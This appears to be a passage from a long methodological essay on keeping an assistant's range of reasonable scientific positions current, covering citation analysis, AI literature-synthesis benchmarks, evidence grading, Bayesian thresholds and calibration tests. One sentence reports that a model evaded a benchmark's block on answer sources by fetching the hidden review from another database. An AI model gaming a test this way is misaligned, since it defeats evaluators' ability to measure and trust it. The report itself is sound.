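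The long process gives the result an authority that no single review has. It also means the text can be several years old, and agreement among so many people tends to favour cautious wording. The full chapters are more useful than the summary for an assistant's range, since they have space to describe minority positions. Few other fields have anything comparable, so most maintainers will need to do without.

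### Looking for camps in the citations

In *The Temporal Structure of Scientific Consensus Formation* (2010), Uri Shwed and Peter Bearman proposed measuring consensus from citation patterns, without surveying scientists or reading their papers. They treated a literature as a network, with papers as points and citations as links. If a field has split into rival camps, papers mostly cite others from the same camp. As the field comes to agree, the network divides less clearly into groups.

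The usual measure of such divisions is modularity. An algorithm sorts the papers into clusters, and then

Q = Σ [L_c/L − (d_c/2L)²],

where the sum runs over the clusters, L is the number of links in the whole network, L_c the number inside cluster c, and d_c the number of link ends that belong to papers in c. The first term is the share of citations that stay inside the cluster, and the second is the share expected if papers cited each other at random. Two equal camps that never cite each other give Q = 2 × (1/2 − 1/4) = 0.5. If the citations ignore the camps, Q is about zero. Shwed and Bearman followed the divisions over time, allowing for the growth of the literature, on questions that science had settled, such as whether smoking causes cancer and whether coffee does. They then applied the method to disputes that were live at the time, including vaccines and autism.

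The method takes little effort and works on thousands of papers at once. But a cluster may be a subtopic or a technique instead of a rival position, so somebody still has to read a few papers from each. A low Q also doesn't show which position won. The method is weakest on the most recent changes, because new papers need time to collect citations. It works best for choosing which questions deserve a survey or a fresh review.

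### Literature synthesis by AI systems

An AI system can search, read and summarise a literature in minutes. It does some of those jobs much better than others.

AI has done well at screening, which means deciding which search results belong in a review. *Artificial intelligence-driven study selection in systematic reviews of randomized controlled trials* tested three models on five reviews. Working from titles and abstracts, Llama 3.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash kept at least 90% of the eligible studies and cut the number of search results that people had to read by 62% to 97%. Both models are now old. Automated searching has worked less well. Slides on the National Academies website report that automated searches had a recall of 17% compared with searches that people designed, with results ranging from 0% to 97%. *Automation of Living Clinical Practice Guideline Development* reports that language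 models can write a search query but can't yet run the search or the screening alone to the standard of a systematic review.

Writing the conclusion is the hardest part. In *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?*, Jung, Diniz and colleagues (2026) turned more than 9,000 Cochrane reviews into questions and asked eight AI systems to reach conclusions from the open web. To stop the systems copying the answer, the researchers blocked the Cochrane reviews and any search results dated after each review's publication. They split every conclusion into single facts. Precision is the share of the system's facts that the review supports, reduced by a penalty for contradictions. Recall is the share of the review's facts that the system included, and F1 is the harmonic mean of the two. If the review supports half of a system's facts and contradicts a tenth, and the system includes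 30% of the review's facts, its precision is 0.45, its recall is 0.30 and its F1 is 0.36.

The best system, OpenAI's o3-deep-research, scored 0.337. Without the block, every system scored 0.020 to 0.172 higher, so part of their apparent skill came from finding the finished review. One model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, got around the block by recalling a review's identifier and requesting the article from a different database, until the researchers blocked that too.

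These scores probably make the systems look worse than they are. A true and relevant statement counts against precision if the Cochrane review doesn't support it, and two doctors who labelled the same facts for precision agreed only 69% of the time. Newer models may also do better. But consumer products such as Google's AI Overview and OpenEvidence scored only 0.361 to 0.522 with the reviews available to them, and some of their conclusions contradicted the reviews. Zou, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested language models on two topics in liver disease and reached the conclusion in their title, *Closing the screening gap but not the writing gap*.

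AI tools may not save time either. In Nature's *Why AI can't be trusted to write scientific reviews*, Cochrane's editor-in-chief reports that the whole process took longer with the tools Cochrane had tested than it did manually. For a reference range, it makes sense for a person to design the search, a model to screen the results, and a person to write the positions. A second model can then look for positions the person missed, since a false lead takes only a few minutes to check.

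| Source | Speed | Cost | Typical error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Systematic review | Often more than a year | A trained team | Out of date but still authoritative |
| Living review | About five months from search to publication at Cochrane during COVID-19 | From minutes to 32 hours a month per author | Updates stop and nobody announces it |
| Expert survey | Weeks to months | Modest, plus specialists' time | Wrong population, leading wording, few replies |
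| Assessment body | Several years | Hundreds of authors | Caution, and little room for minority views |
| Citation analysis | Days | Low | Subtopics that look like rival camps |
| AI synthesis | Minutes to hours | Very low | Missing findings, some contradictions |

### Grading each position

A bare list makes a speculative position look as well supported as a well-tested one. In medicine, reviewers usually address this with GRADE, a system that rates the certainty of evidence as high, moderate, low or very low. Evidence from randomised trials starts at high, and evidence from observational studies traditionally starts at low. Reviewers then lower the rating for any of five problems: a risk of bias in the studies, inconsistent results, evidence about patients or outcomes other than those in question, imprecise estimates, and signs that unfavourable studies went unpublished. They can raise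 the rating of observational evidence if, for example, the effect is very large or grows with the dose.

The pooled result of the 2011 trials of antibiotics after a urinary infection was consistent with a large benefit or with harm. That imprecision is a clear reason to lower the certainty rating, and the flaws in the older trials are a reason to lower it again, to low. Reviewers who use GRADE often write "reduces" when certainty is high, "probably reduces" when it is moderate and "may reduce" when it is low, so one would normally read Cochrane's "may reduce" of 2019 as a sign of low certainty.

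The ratings involve judgment. Natarajan and colleagues describe a living review of psoriasis treatments whose authors switched to a revised tool for judging bias. For one main outcome, 45% of the trials changed category, even though the trials were the same. An entry should therefore record who gave the rating and which version of the method they used.

Unlike GRADE, the IPCC's scale takes into account how many experts agree. The IPCC rates the evidence as limited, medium or robust and the agreement as low, medium or high, then combines the two into one of five levels of confidence, from very low to very high. Where it can put a probability on a result, it uses a second set of terms, in which "likely" means at least 66%, "very likely" at least 90% and "virtually certain" at least 99%.

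The IPCC's separate ratings for evidence and agreement suit a reference range, because a position can have good evidence without much agreement, or the reverse. The ratings also work in fields without randomised trials, including alignment. The assistant then has to keep the grade when it answers. Buck and colleagues warn that AI intermediaries could dilute the IPCC's careful language about uncertainty. If an assistant turns "low confidence" into "scientists think", readers lose much of the information the grade was meant to give them.

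### When the field has been using the assistant

All these methods assume that the field formed its views independently of the assistant. That assumption was safe when hardly any scientists used AI assistants. Now a researcher may ask an assistant which hypotheses are credible, design a study around the answer and publish the results. The next model may train on that paper, and a maintainer who surveys the field could then be measuring the assistant's earlier opinions.

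*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) models this loop mathematically. A group of N members, made up of people and one language model, tries to estimate an unknown number. In each round, every person takes a noisy measurement of it. The language model combines everyone's current beliefs, giving each a weight λ₁, and sends back the result. Each person gives that result a weight λ₂ and combines it with their own measurements. People mistakenly treat the language model's answer as independent evidence, although it includes what they told it in the previous round, so they count their own beliefs twice.

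To see what happens, follow one unit of confidence around the loop. The language model passes λ₂ of it to each of the N − 1 people, then takes back λ₁ of what each received. After a full circuit the unit has become

(N − 1)λ₁λ₂.

If this value is below 1, the echo fades and the measurements lead everyone to the true value. If it is above 1, the echo grows exponentially while new measurements arrive at a constant rate. Chance errors from the first few rounds then outweigh all later measurements, and the group becomes certain of a wrong answer. Qiu and colleagues prove that above the threshold, the probability of settling on the true value is zero. With 100 people, weights slightly above 0.1 in each direction are enough to cross it.

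In their simulation, 100 copies of GPT-4.1-Nano, a small OpenAI model, played people, and another copy played the authority they consulted. On each of four political and social questions from Reddit, opinions bunched near one extreme. The researchers then analysed WildChat, a set of 837,989 real conversations with ChatGPT models over a year. They measured how varied the users' moral, political and religious concepts were, and checked whether the trend changed suddenly when a new model version replaced an old one. On their main measure, diversity turned downwards at all three switches they could study. Overall, though, diversity fell among GPT-4 users and rose among GPT-3.5 users. When the researchers followed heavy users individually, all six measures pointed downwards, but only two were statistically significant.

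This evidence is thin support for a large claim. Qiu and colleagues call it early-stage and say they don't know why the drops occurred. Their equations assume that nobody notices the double counting and that people never talk to one another. The simulated people received no new evidence, which is what normally changes scientists' minds. None of the data concerns science, and Qiu and colleagues only suggest that authors and reviewers who all use language models might create an echo chamber. The mechanism is plausible enough to guard against, but nobody has yet shown a scientific field locking in a false belief this way.

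The growth of AI-assisted writing is much better documented. Boboris (2026) reports in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* that arXiv, the main preprint server for physics, mathematics and computer science, received 20,569 submissions in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. The September 2026 submissions produced almost 9,000 support tickets. Since 1 October, arXiv has limited each submitter to two papers a month. Boboris explains that there used to be a practical limit to how fast people could write papers, and volunteer moderators dealt with the few who far exceeded it. AI tools have removed that limit. The cap is a "stopgap" while arXiv works out what good practice is and improves its moderation.

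The cap hasn't reduced total submissions so far. They rose to a record 42,152 in October, as Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) reported. One reason may be that the cap applies only to whoever submits a paper, so large collaborations can take turns, as the blogger telescoper (2026) pointed out. Avasthi (2026) objects to the cap because it ties the pace of published science to the time that volunteer moderators have. Her point is fair, since a paper written with AI can report a good experiment. But the growth in submissions makes the number of papers a worse measure of support for a position, which can now gain fifty papers without any new data.

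Reviews carry a particular risk. *Usable Is Not Enough* (2026) warns that an unchecked AI synthesis can enter the literature with the credibility of a systematic review, and that later reviews and models may then build on it.

### Counting evidence instead of papers

The standard formula for correlated measurements shows how little repetition adds. If n papers are equally reliable and the errors of any two have correlation ρ, together they are worth

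n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent papers. Twenty papers with a correlation of 0.5 are worth 1.9, and a thousand are worth just under 2. Nobody knows ρ exactly, but papers that reanalyse one dataset will have a high one.

The most useful check is to remove retracted papers and trace each remaining paper to its data. This means identifying the trial registration number or patient cohort in medicine, and the models and test sets in alignment, where ten papers about one open model may all depend on a quirk of that model. The maintainer then records the number of independent datasets beside the number of papers. If a position has gained many papers in two years but no new datasets, its evidence has barely changed.

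Other checks deal with the feedback loop between the assistant and the field. Specialists should answer a survey before they see the assistant's summary of the question, and say whether they have recently consulted an assistant about it. A person should draft the list of positions, because a list drafted by the assistant won't show what it left out, and a second model may leave out the same things. Someone who holds each minority position should read the sentence that describes it. It also helps to compare the list with reviews from before about 2023, when few researchers used these tools. If a position has since disappeared, the maintainer should be able to name the evidence that led researchers to drop it.

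A first draft of the entry on the antibiotics question would have two positions. Cochrane's 2019 review found, with low certainty, that long-term antibiotics may lower the risk of another infection a little, while the 2022 expert panel said they have no effect. The share of paediatricians who hold each position stays blank until someone asks them. Cochrane's review is seven years old, and half of the reviews that Shojania and colleagues studied needed updating within 5.5 years. The maintainer should therefore repeat Cochrane's search, covering the time since it ended, before putting today's date on the entry.

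## Deciding when a position enters, loses standing or returns

Repeating Cochrane's search may find a new trial of antibiotics after a urinary infection. Someone then has to decide whether both positions in the entry still belong there, and whether the trial supports a third. People who decide this case by case tend to hold findings they dislike to a higher standard. A written rule makes them put their judgments into numbers that others can check, though it doesn't remove this bias.

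A simple rule gives each position a weight, revises the weights when a finding arrives, and drops any position that falls too far behind the leader. Let w_i be the weight of position i, with all the weights adding up to 1. Let L_i be the likelihood of the finding under that position, meaning the probability of such a result if the position is true. The new weight is

w_i′ = w_i L_i / Σ_j w_j L_j,

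which is Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities. Dividing by the sum makes the weights add up to 1 again. Position i stays in the reasonable range if

w_i′ ≥ α × (the largest new weight),

where α is a fraction that the maintainer chooses in advance. With α = 1/20, a position stays unless the leader has more than 20 times its weight.

Suppose a field has three positions, A, B and C, with weights of 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10. A new study gets a result that had a probability of 0.20 if A is true, 0.60 if B is and 0.05 if C is. Multiplying each weight by the matching probability gives 0.12, 0.18 and 0.005, which add up to 0.305. Dividing each product by 0.305 gives new weights of about 0.39, 0.59 and 0.02. B now leads, and C drops out of the range of reasonable positions.

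| | Weight before | Likelihood | Weight after | Weight after, at half trust |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.39 | 0.51 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.44 |
| C | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Bar (1/20 of the leader) | 0.030 | | 0.030 | 0.026 |

The last column is for a maintainer who trusts the study half as much, perhaps because it is small or nobody has repeated it. The calculation is the same, except that it raises each likelihood to a power t between 0 and 1. At t = 1 the study counts in full, and at t = 0 it changes nothing, because every likelihood becomes 1. At t = 0.5, A keeps a narrow lead and all three positions stay. As t rises, B overtakes A at about 0.63 and C drops out at about 0.76. If specialists can't say whether t should be 0.7 or 0.8, they don't yet have grounds to remove C.

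If the journal later withdraws the study, the maintainer repeats the calculation without it. The weights of A, B and C go back to 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10, and C returns with a sixth of the leader's weight. This works only if the maintainer kept C's weight on file. Otherwise A gets 0.67 and B gets 0.33, and C stays out because of a withdrawn study.

### Setting the likelihoods

Only the ratios between the likelihoods matter. Specialists can say that a result was three times as probable under B as under A without knowing either probability. It is best to ask them about each possible result before the outcome is known, because afterwards people tend to feel that their own position predicted it.

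Papers that reanalyse the same dataset should count as a single finding. In the example, if the maintainer counted the study and three reanalyses of its data separately, A would fall below a twentieth of B's weight and only B would remain in the range.

For clinical trials, the likelihoods can come from the published estimate. Take three positions on long-term antibiotics after a urinary infection: that they have no effect (a risk ratio of 1), that they have a small benefit (0.8), and that they have the large benefit that the early trials appeared to show (0.36). If a review estimates a ratio of r, with a standard error of s on the logarithmic scale, the likelihood of a position that predicts a ratio of r₀ is approximately proportional to

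exp(−(ln r − ln r₀)² / 2s²).

Cochrane's 2011 estimate from the trials at low risk of bias was 0.68, with a confidence interval from 0.48 to 0.95, which makes s about 0.17. Starting from equal weights, "no effect" gets 0.12, "small benefit" 0.88 and "large benefit" 0.002. "Large benefit" leaves the range, but "no effect" stays, with roughly an eighth of the weight of "small benefit". On these trials, the 2022 expert panel's view was therefore less likely but still reasonable. Using the estimate from all the trials, 0.75 with an interval from 0.36 to 1.53, the weights are 0.40, 0.53 and 0.07, and all three positions stay. The range therefore depends on whether the maintainer counts the weaker trials, and the entry should record that choice.

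### Where the threshold comes from

Statisticians call this kind of cut-off Occam's window and use it to keep large calculations manageable. Onorante and Raftery (2014), in *Dynamic Model Averaging in Large Model Spaces Using Dynamic Occam's Window*, used it to estimate current economic growth in the euro area. Their 25 candidate indicators could be combined into more than 33 million forecasting models, nearly all of them useless. They kept only models with at least a set fraction of the best model's weight. Each time new data arrived, they added models similar to the surviving ones, weighed them all and applied the cut-off again, so a model that had dropped out could return.

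Onorante and Raftery report that Madigan and Raftery used 1/20 when they introduced the method in 1994, and that later users chose lower values. The value 1/20 is a convention, not derived from a theory of which scientific positions are reasonable, so a maintainer should check whether the range would differ at 1/10 or 1/50.

### When specialists disagree about the weights

The rule needs one starting weight for each position, but specialists seldom agree on one. In the example, C would have survived the study at full trust if it had started at 0.18 instead of 0.10, with the difference taken from A. Imprecise probability handles such disagreement by using a set of probability distributions instead of one. A maintainer could do the same by asking each member of a panel for starting weights and updating each set separately. A position would then leave only if it fell below the bar under every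 member's weights.

This protects minority positions, but it can also stop the range from ever narrowing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* calls this problem belief inertia. If the starting probabilities for a hypothesis run from 0 to 1, they normally still do after new evidence, because someone who starts out certain stays certain. In the same way, one panel member who refuses to change their mind could keep a position in the range permanently.

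A remedy is to stop counting members whose starting views made the evidence very improbable. Cattaneo calls this the α-cut in *A Continuous Updating Rule for Imprecise Probabilities*. It keeps a member only if the probability they gave the evidence is at least α times the highest that any member gave. Suppose one member starts with a weight of 0.98 on C and another is certain of B. C's supporter gave the study's result a probability of about 0.06, and B's supporter gave it 0.60. The ratio is a tenth, so with α = 1/20 both stay on the panel. After a second, independent study with the same result, the ratio is below 1/50, and the cut removes C's supporter.

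Peden, Radzvilas and colleagues (2025), in *Ambiguity, Coherence and Performance*, found several faults in the α-cut when they tried it on bets about a coin of unknown bias. With α set at 0.75, a single toss that landed heads ruled out a fair coin. The range of probabilities could then stop narrowing, because in their version the lowest probability of heads was three quarters of the highest. A player who started in complete ignorance put the probability of heads between 0.75 and 1 after one head, and would still put it there after 200. In a variant of the game, a player using the rule paid 1.20 for a pair of bets that could only return 1. Over runs of 1,000 games, the α-cut did no better than ordinary updating of the whole set. *Learning by Ignoring the Most Wrong* defends a rule of this kind, but accepts a weaker standard of coherence to make learning possible.

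Most of these faults matter less for a range of positions. With α = 1/20 and equal starting weights, it takes five heads in a row to drop the view that a coin is fair in favour of the view that it has two heads. The rule also multiplies the weights after every finding, so it doesn't stall in the same way, and the weights always add up to 1.

One of Peden and colleagues' objections still applies at low values of α. In a fair lottery with 1,000 tickets, the winning ticket had a 1/1,000 probability of being drawn. If someone had rigged the draw for that ticket, the probability was 1. A test based only on likelihoods would therefore reject fairness after every draw. Starting weights prevent this because nobody gave much weight beforehand to the draw being rigged for that particular ticket. But they don't help if someone proposes that hypothesis after seeing the draw and the maintainer gives it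 a generous weight.

### How a range widens

A range can widen when the leading position loses its support because a journal retracts a study or a reanalysis finds an error in it. The maintainer then removes the study from the calculation, as in the example, and checks the findings that relied on it. A review that pooled the study's data needs a new estimate, and the maintainer may also have to remove a second paper on the same patients.

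The range can also widen when someone thinks of a new hypothesis. The philosopher Kyle Stanford describes this problem of unconceived alternatives in *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006). He argues from the history of science that researchers have repeatedly settled on the best theory they had when nobody had yet thought of another that the evidence supported equally well. One reply is that far more people search for alternatives in modern fields than in the nineteenth-century biology Stanford studied. That probably makes the problem smaller, but nobody can say by how much.

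The α rule cannot solve this problem, because the weights add up to 1 over the listed positions, as if one of them had to be true. It can give a warning, though. The sum in the formula, 0.305 in the example, is the probability that the listed positions together gave to the result. If that sum is much lower than it would be for the results the positions led people to expect, none of them predicted what happened, and it is time to look for a new one. (The warning needs actual probabilities. Ratios aren't enough.)

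When a new hypothesis appears, the maintainer has to give it a weight. Its supporters may have designed it to fit the existing findings, so it shouldn't get full credit for fitting them. One cautious method is to take a weight of, say, 0.10 proportionally from the other positions and treat the existing findings as neutral evidence about the new hypothesis. Its weight then stays at 0.10 until it predicts something new. This can be too strict, because old evidence should count if the hypothesis would have predicted it without being designed to fit it. General relativity, for example, earned credit in 1915 for explaining an oddity in Mercury's orbit that astronomers had known about since 1859, because the theory had no adjustable number that Einstein could have tuned to fit the orbit.

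Adding a strong position can also push out a weak one. *Bayesian Additive Regression Trees using Bayesian Model Averaging* (2015) describes this effect in Occam's window, where a better model raises the standard for inclusion and models that used to meet it may no longer do so. A maintainer who adds a position should therefore recheck all the others. If only one study supports the new position, it would be wise to wait before removing any others because of it.

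Finally, a position can return because a conflicting result lowers confidence in the leader. Suppose A has a weight of 0.90, B has 0.07 and C has 0.03, so C is below the bar. A new result is twice as probable under B or C as under A. The weights become 0.82, 0.13 and 0.05. C now has a fifteenth of A's weight, which is enough for it to return, even though the result didn't favour C over B.

A range can widen even when new data resemble the old. In *Learning Under Ambiguity*, Epstein and Schneider (2007) describe draws from a series of urns, each with five balls. One ball has the same colour in every urn, but a different person chooses the other four each time. With a lenient threshold of 0.001 for keeping an explanation, the range of probabilities that the fixed ball is black was wider after 20 draws than after five, although the share of black draws was the same. The longer record allowed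 more explanations of how the other balls' colours had varied, but the range narrowed with still more draws.

### Separate bars for entering and leaving

With a single threshold for inclusion, a position close to it may leave and return with every minor study. If the threshold is 0.05 and the position's weight relative to the leading position goes from 0.052 to 0.048 and then to 0.051, it leaves and returns for no good reason. Separate thresholds for entering and leaving prevent this. A position might need a tenth of the leading position's weight to enter, but leave only when it falls below a twentieth. Between the two, it keeps the status it had.

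There are also substantive reasons to make entry harder. Anyone can propose a hypothesis, and AI tools have made it easy to write a paper around one. An established position has usually survived attempts to refute it, which a new one hasn't yet faced. But if entry is too hard, the assistant won't mention a promising idea until most specialists have heard of it.

Comparing the harm from the two possible mistakes helps to set the level. Suppose that leaving out a true position does k times as much harm as listing a false one. Listing a position with probability p is then worthwhile if pk > 1 − p, that is, if

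p > 1/(k + 1).

If an omission is 19 times as harmful, the bar is 1/20. In basic research, where omissions are the costlier mistake, k could be 50 or more. For a treatment with serious side effects, k may be close to 1 or below it, because listing the treatment as reasonable may lead a doctor to use it. (This bar is an absolute probability and α is relative to the leader, but the two are close when one position has most of the weight.)

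If a position was removed because of a study that has since been withdrawn, the removal was a mistake. The maintainer should restore the position's earlier status without requiring it to meet the higher standard for entry.

### Lowering a position's standing instead of deleting it

Deleting a position makes the outcome depend on the order in which studies appear. Suppose that after the study that removed C, a second study gets a result with a probability of 0.10 under A or B and 0.60 under C. If the maintainer has deleted C, the second study can't restore it. If the same two studies arrive in the opposite order, C is never deleted and ends with a weight of 0.09. Cattaneo acknowledges that the α-cut has this flaw and suggests keeping the likelihoods as part of the model. Epstein and Schneider retest every theory against the whole record after each observation, so no theory is discarded for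 good. Both approaches require keeping a record of the positions that have dropped out.

A record of C is also useful when someone asks the assistant about it, such as a researcher who has read about C in an old textbook. If the maintainer has deleted every trace of C, the assistant may fall back on what it learned in training, which could be the outdated view. It would be more helpful if the assistant explained that some specialists used to hold C, which study made it much less probable, and when that study appeared.

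The entry can give every position a status, such as "leading", "credible", "no longer supported" or "withdrawn", next to its grade of certainty. The assistant presents leading and credible positions whenever someone asks the general question, and mentions the others only if the user asks about them or about the history of the question. This keeps the reasonable range short while preserving the information needed to reverse a decision. Deleting a position is easier to justify when it rests on invented data or when describing it in detail would be dangerous. Even then, the maintainer should keep a private note of the decision.

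Lowering a position's standing helps readers only if the assistant tells them about it. Sorensen and colleagues noted in 2024 that language models struggled to state how well supported each answer is.

### Evidence or expert opinion

Sorensen and colleagues define a reasonable answer partly by evidence, and the α rule applies that part of the definition. A range based on expert opinion would instead include every position that, say, at least 5% of specialists hold.

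Supporters of setting the range by evidence rather than expert opinion can point to thrombolytic drugs for heart attacks, which most experts began recommending years after the evidence supported them. Expert opinion can also change without new data, and a survey's result depends on which specialists receive it.

Supporters of an opinion-led range can answer that somebody has to set the likelihoods, and that specialists know things that published estimates leave out. In September 2011, the OPERA collaboration reported that neutrinos sent from CERN to a laboratory in Italy had arrived about 60 nanoseconds earlier than light would have, a difference of about six standard errors. At full trust, such a result can multiply the odds of faster-than-light travel by tens of millions, and even at half trust by thousands. Most physicists expected an error, and in 2012 the team found a loose fibre-optic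 cable.

Better arithmetic would have avoided some of this problem. Raising likelihoods to a power suits a study that is weak but sound, but it poorly represents the possibility that the equipment failed and the result means nothing. Suppose there is a one in ten chance of a fault, and a fault could produce the result as easily as a real effect could. The result can then raise the odds of a real effect at most tenfold, however small the standard error. But only someone who knows the experiment can say whether one in ten is about right, so even an evidence-led range relies on expert judgment.

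It is probably best to let either evidence or specialist opinion bring a position in, and to record which it was. A new result with few adherents would appear as "supported by one trial, not yet widely discussed". A position that specialists hold despite poor evidence would stay, with a lower standing and an explanation. A position would leave only when its evidence had fallen below the threshold and few specialists still defended it. On antibiotics, "small benefit" would enter on the trial evidence. "No effect" would enter on both grounds, because its evidence meets the threshold and an expert panel endorsed it. In AI alignment, the evidence on many questions is thin, so these decisions will have to rely more on opinion, and specialists' reasons matter more than their number.

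### Narrowing early or late

Listing a position for too long can mislead readers about the state of a field. Maxwell and Jules Boykoff's *Balance as Bias* (2004), the best-known study of this false balance, examined articles about global warming in four leading American newspapers from 1988 to 2002. Just over half of the articles gave roughly equal attention to the view that people were contributing to warming and the view that natural variation could explain it. Climate scientists were far less evenly divided. The reporters were following a professional norm of hearing both sides, and readers could reasonably conclude that the science was still unsettled.

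An assistant that presents every position could make weak ones look credible on thousands of questions. People who profit from doubt would also have a reason to produce new papers, since a few might be enough to keep a weak position in the assistant's answers. Saying how strongly the evidence supports each position reduces the harm, but a reader in a hurry may remember only that there are two sides. This is a strong reason to drop weak positions promptly when the evidence is clear, especially in answers for patients or policymakers.

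The opposite case comes mainly from computer models of scientific communities. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) describes a model by the philosopher Kevin Zollman in which doctors can use an old drug, A, which works half the time, or a new one, B. They know that B is either slightly better or slightly worse than A. It is in fact better, and works 50.1% of the time. Each doctor starts with a random degree of confidence in B. In every round, doctors who think B is better give it to 1,000 patients, and the others give A. Each doctor then uses Bayes' rule to update their confidence based on their own results and those of the colleagues they are connected to.

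The group can go wrong because it learns about B only when some doctors use it. If B is better, 1,000 patients should produce 501 successes on average, and if it is worse, 499. Chance moves the number by about 16 in either direction, so unlucky batches are common. If everyone sees every result, a few unlucky batches can lead the whole group to stop using B, and nobody then collects the data that would correct the mistake. If the doctors form a ring in which each sees only two neighbours' results, some are likely to keep using B for longer. In Zollman's simulations, sparsely connected groups were slower to agree but more often agreed on the better drug.

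In a later version, published in 2010, Zollman found that more extreme starting beliefs had the same protective effect, because doctors who hold them take longer to change their minds. But disagreement has to end eventually, and a group with both limited information and extreme beliefs does worse than a group with only one of them. Zollman writes that "both together make the diversity too stable", in a passage quoted in Concept Cartography's *transient diversity*.

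Rosenstock and colleagues ran the model with many other settings and found that sparse connections have an advantage only on hard problems. For ten doctors with 1,000 patients each, the advantage fell below 2% when B's success rate was 0.51, and they could detect none at 0.525 or above. At 0.525, the expected number of successes is 525 if B is better and 475 if it is worse. That gap is about three times the chance variation, so unlucky batches rarely mislead anyone. The advantage also shrank as the group grew. With 100 doctors and a success rate of 0.501, the fully connected group reached the right answer 99.12% of the time, after 20 rounds on average. The ring always reached it but needed 1,977 rounds.

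Less communication can even do harm. Rosenstock and colleagues cite a model by Holman and Bruner in which some members only want to promote their own view, and better-connected groups do better. They also doubt that anyone knows which real communities resemble which model. In all the models they discuss, though, a group needs a period of disagreement before it settles on a view.

Other work supports that narrower claim. *Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving* argues that many habits and structures that help groups solve problems do so by preserving a variety of solutions for longer. Wu and O'Connor (2023), in *How Should We Promote Transient Diversity in Science?*, agree that variety is crucial but warn that methods of creating it can delay agreement on a theory that works.

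An assistant can use the models to judge when to be patient. A shared assistant that reports every result to everyone makes a field more like the fully connected group. According to Rosenstock and colleagues, early agreement is risky when there are few researchers, little data and little difference between the theories. Parts of alignment research meet at least the first two conditions. A treatment tested on thousands of patients in large trials usually meets none of them, so waiting in that case mostly prolongs false balance.

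A field can be patient without hiding results. Rosenstock and colleagues recommend that some researchers keep testing a theory that seems less promising, or that the field require more data before it accepts or rejects one. An assistant can support both by naming the less favoured position and the experiment that would test it. The maintainer of a small field's range could also require two independent datasets before removing any position. In the example, C would then stay in the range after the single study, marked with its weight of 0.02, until a second group's data confirmed the result.

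## How well models weigh new evidence themselves

Setting likelihoods by hand takes specialists' time, and a busy field may produce a relevant paper every day. Specialists would have much less to do if the assistant's own model could read each paper and revise the range itself. The model would have to judge how strongly a result favours one position over another, combine that result with earlier ones, and leave the range alone when nothing relevant has changed. Researchers have tested these abilities separately, mostly on models that developers have since replaced.

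### Good rankings, poor probabilities

*Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (Igoe, Grand and colleagues, 2026) introduces EDB-Bio, the test that comes closest to a maintainer's job. It contains 96,000 biological hypotheses about how drugs change gene activity in cancer cells, which genes those cells need to grow, and which genetic variants influence which human traits. Each hypothesis was tested in a real experiment, and the researchers hide the result. The model receives up to 16 results from other experiments, some closely related and some irrelevant, and estimates the probability that the hidden result supports the hypothesis.

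One hypothesis is that the drug belumosudil lowers the activity of the gene SGMS2 in a line of bowel cancer cells. The evidence includes two experiments on other cell lines, in which the drug raised the gene's activity, strongly in one and slightly in the other. After reasoning through the evidence, a model assigned the hypothesis a probability of 0.2.

The main measure is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 for a supported hypothesis and 0 for any other. Lower scores are better. Half of the hypotheses in the benchmark are true, so a forecaster who always says 0.5 scores 0.25. In summer 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.288 and Claude Opus 5 scored 0.277, so neither beat that constant forecast. (OpenAI and Anthropic have both released newer models since.)

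Yet both models separated likely hypotheses from unlikely ones fairly well. The usual measure is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen true hypothesis gets a higher probability than a randomly chosen false one. Guessing gives 0.5. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 0.737 and Opus 5 reached 0.752.

The two models scored badly because their probabilities were generally too low, which may be partly because of how the benchmark was built. Only about 9% of all measurements in the drug data show a significant effect, but the researchers picked the hypotheses so that half would be true. A model that gives low probabilities because most drugs don't affect most genes is right about the biology but loses points on the test. Telling the models to start from 0.5 made their probabilities a little more accurate but their rankings worse.

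A simple statistical correction did better. The researchers fitted two numbers per subject to half of each model's answers and applied them to the other half, which improved Opus 5's score to 0.200 and GPT-5.6 Sol's to 0.206. Most of the problem was therefore in the scale the models used, which can be corrected with enough questions from the same field whose answers are known.

### Training a model to give honest probabilities

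Another remedy is to train the model with a proper scoring rule, which gives the best expected score to a forecaster who states the true probability. The Brier score is one. If a hypothesis is true with probability q and the model says p, its expected score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q),

which is lowest when p equals q. Exaggeration and excessive caution both cost points.

Igoe and colleagues used this rule to train Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model from Alibaba, and called the result Ibis0. Qwen3 had scored 0.334 when it answered without reasoning first, and Ibis0 scored 0.193. A second version, which outputs a number directly instead of writing it as text, scored 0.177 with an AUROC of 0.820. Its lead slightly overstates how well it weighs new evidence. On the genetic data, it gave the right answer an average probability of 0.73 before it had seen any evidence, probably because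 people inherit neighbouring variants together, so what it learned about one variant in training applied to another in the test.

The improvement carried over poorly to new subjects. When the researchers trained the second version on two subjects and tested it on the third, it scored 0.234 on gene dependency, 0.254 on drugs and 0.299 on genetic variants. The last two scores are worse than it would get by always predicting 0.5. The model kept 58% to 86% of the improvement in calibration, meaning how well its probabilities matched how often the hypotheses were true, but almost none of the improvement in separating true hypotheses from false ones. Even the calibration may have carried over only because half of the hypotheses were true in every subject. A model trained to weigh evidence in cancer biology may be no better at weighing it in immunology, and there is little reason to expect any benefit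 in alignment research.

### Updates that are too large

For a maintainer who applies the α rule, the size of each update matters more than the final probability. When a model's probability for a hypothesis goes from p to p′, the weight it has given the new evidence, in decibans, is

w = 10 log₁₀ [ (p′/(1 − p′)) / (p/(1 − p)) ].

Moving from 50% to 67% doubles the odds, a change of about 3 decibans, while moving from 50% to 91% multiplies them by ten, a change of 10 decibans.

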